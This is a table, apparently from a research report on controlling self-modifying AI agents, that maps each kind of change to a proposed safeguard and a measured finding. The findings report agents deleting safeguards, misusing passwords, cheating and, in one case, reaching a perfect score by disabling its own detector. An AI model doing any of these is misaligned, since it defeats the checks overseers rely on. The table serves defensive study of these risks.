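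| Ordinary prompt edit | A significance test, plus occasional tests with safeguards removed | The greedy gate accepted 48% of safeguard deletions in AppWorld, and the paired gate 4% |
| Safety text or permissions | Write protection; human approval for anything looser | With frozen safety text, password misuse under a weaker model was 1.9% in So and colleagues' free-rewriting loops |
| Tests, scorers or logs | Write protection; approval by someone outside the loop | A Darwin Gödel Machine agent reached a perfect score by disabling its detector |
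| Saved memory | Regular safety comparisons with an agent that has no saved notes | SE-Agent's refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with its notes |
| Workflow | A refusal test before acceptance | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after AFlow's changes |
| Training data, settings or weights | Full safety tests against the original model, an audit not used for selection, and human approval | Safety fell in every self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested; longer training on insecure code turned no significant loss into a large one in DeepSeek-V3.1 |
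| Different model in an existing harness | Repeat all safety tests with the new model | One reduced harness led to password misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B |
| New frontier model as proposer | A wait that ends only when the model passes its tests and the team has measured the gate's catch rate again | Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models in Gray Swan's scenarios |
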